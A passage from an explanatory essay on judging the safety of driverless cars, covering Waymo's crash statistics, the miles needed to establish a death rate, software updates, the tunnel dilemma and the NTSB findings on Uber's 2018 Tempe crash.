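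Human crashes are also harder to count. Robotaxi companies in the United States have to report crashes to a federal regulator, whereas human drivers often don't call the police after a minor crash. If humans have two reported crashes per million miles and a robotaxi has one, the robotaxi's rate is 50 per cent lower. If researchers estimate that a third of human crashes went unreported, the human rate rises to three, and the robotaxi's rate is 67 per cent lower. The adjustment is reasonable but still an estimate, and it matters less for serious injuries, which people nearly always report.

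Waymo conducted the research itself, so independent checks are important. Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't depend on police reports. The Department for Transport cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. But Waymo supplied data for that study too. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry's safety claims, has argued that Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show that they cause fewer deaths.

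All these comparisons are with ordinary drivers, including drunk ones, rather than with the careful driver described in the UK Act. In the invented population above, a car would need 49 per cent fewer crashes than the average to match the attentive drivers. Reductions of 80 or 90 per cent are probably enough to match such drivers, at least for injuries in the cities Waymo serves. They don't show how safe another company's cars are, or how safe Waymo's would be in a British winter.

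### How many miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves on deaths. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has a death rate of r per mile, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is approximately e^(−rn). To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no worse than the human one, it has to travel so far that a car with the human rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting there without a death:

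n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12 and a half years to drive the required distance. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Safe cars can easily fail this test:

| The car's true death rate | Chance of 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
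| Same as humans | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 74% |

A car twice as safe as a human would fail the test almost four times out of five. Failing would show only that the evidence was still too weak, not that the car was dangerous. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes much longer, because it requires about 96 deaths (1.96/√96 = 0.2). At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

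Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million miles without a driver by December 2025 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Waymo*). Even if no deaths had occurred over that distance, the record would show only that the death rate was probably below 1.76 per 100 million miles.

The comparison also depends on which deaths researchers count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human figure of 1.09 covers all road deaths, including those of people killed by another person's driving. If researchers left such deaths out of Waymo's total, they would have to leave them out of the human total too.

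### What a software update does to the record

The same version of the software must drive all 275 million miles. Human drivers change slowly, but a company can replace the software in every car overnight, and each update restarts the count. If a fleet drives 20 million miles between updates and nobody dies, those miles alone show only that the current version's death rate is probably below 15 per 100 million miles, which is 14 times the human rate.

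To decide how much of the earlier record still applies after an update, somebody has to know what changed and what it could affect, which the record of outcomes can't show. Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict if the update only corrected a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen, but they shouldn't all count if it replaced the software that detects pedestrians.

A good safety case for a new parking routine might show that the routine runs only below five miles per hour, that the rest of the code is identical, and that the car passed the same simulated emergencies as before. A regulator could then carry over the car's highway crash record and ask for new evidence about parking. This is much harder if one large neural network controls everything, because retraining it to park better may also change how the car drives around cyclists. Engineers can repeat their tests, but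 they can't show that the rest of the system is unchanged.

The Department for Transport left software updates out of its draft principles and suggests handling them through conditions on each authorization. Those conditions will largely determine how long a British car's good record remains evidence of its safety.

### The child and the passenger

A low crash rate doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. Arnold and Scheutz cite a 2014 poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a group that surveys public opinion on robot ethics. Respondents considered a driverless car that is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child falls in front of it. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Of the respondents, 64 per cent thought it should carry on and 36 per cent thought it should swerve.

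People also disagreed about how hard the question was. It was easy for 48 per cent, moderately difficult for 28 per cent and difficult for 24 per cent. Even if everyone who found it difficult was in the minority that chose to swerve, a third of that minority did not. So the split was not just a matter of people guessing at a puzzle that baffled them. (These were volunteers on the internet, and their percentages may not match the general public's.)

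Either choice counts as one death in the crash statistics. Two fleets could have identical records even if one always protected the passenger and the other always protected the child. A panel of human judges could compare the two choices, but its verdict would depend on its members. Inspecting the software would at least reveal whether the designers had chosen a rule and what it was, so people could debate it before a fatal crash.

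Cars will seldom face such a clear choice, and an emergency may be over before the software can identify everyone involved. But ordinary driving constantly distributes risk among road users. A car that leaves more room for oncoming trucks may leave less for cyclists. Suppose a new fleet cuts a region's road deaths from 100 a year to 60, while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. Far fewer people die overall, but the fleet has shifted some of the risk onto pedestrians.

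The sixth of the UK's draft principles covers this case, because it would require cars to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. But it does not resolve the tunnel dilemma, because a car that has to minimize risk to "its occupants and other road users" still needs a way to choose when it can protect only one of them.

### What investigators found in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software was driving, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to watch the road. In a table of crashes this is one dead pedestrian. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's own data, and reported this sequence in 2019:

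| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected her and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognized that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car began to slow down and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

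Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms, and expected the operator to handle real emergencies. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

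The car detected her in plenty of time, so better sensors would not have solved the problem. The fault lay in what the software did with the detection and in the company's reliance on the operator. An ethical black box, the recorder that Winfield and Jirotka proposed for robots, would preserve similar evidence after an accident in the hospital.

Uber's earlier crashes would have given little warning. The NTSB counted 37 in the previous 18 months while the software was driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. An engineer who read the design and asked what the car would do if someone crossed the road outside a crosswalk could have predicted trouble, while someone who looked only at the crash figures might have concluded that other drivers were the main danger. Uber's own engineers had access to the design, but somebody also had to ask the question and have the authority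 to keep the cars off the road until there was a good answer.

The records also helped show how responsibility was divided. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, and Arizona's lack of oversight. Only the operator faced criminal charges, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The UK Act would not have protected her, because its immunity for people in self-driving cars does not cover someone whose job is to monitor the driving. The Act would, however, make a company responsible for any car authorized to drive without such a monitor.

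### The evidence for each decision

A regulator deciding whether to let a fleet expand into a new city, with updated software, would need several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Injury crash rates | Did these cars hurt fewer people than human drivers did on the same kinds of road? |
| Miles without a death | How high could the death rate still be? |
| Safety case | Why should the good record continue after an update or in a new city? |
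| Records of a crash | What went wrong, and who can prevent it from happening again? |
| The car's rules about risk, where it has any | Whom will it protect when it cannot protect everyone? |

For Waymo, the answer to the first question is yes, with good evidence for injuries in the cities it has served longest. That is a strong reason to let its cars keep driving in those cities, even if nobody can fully explain how they decide. It is a weaker reason to deploy a new version in London, and no reason to accept whatever the car would do at the tunnel.
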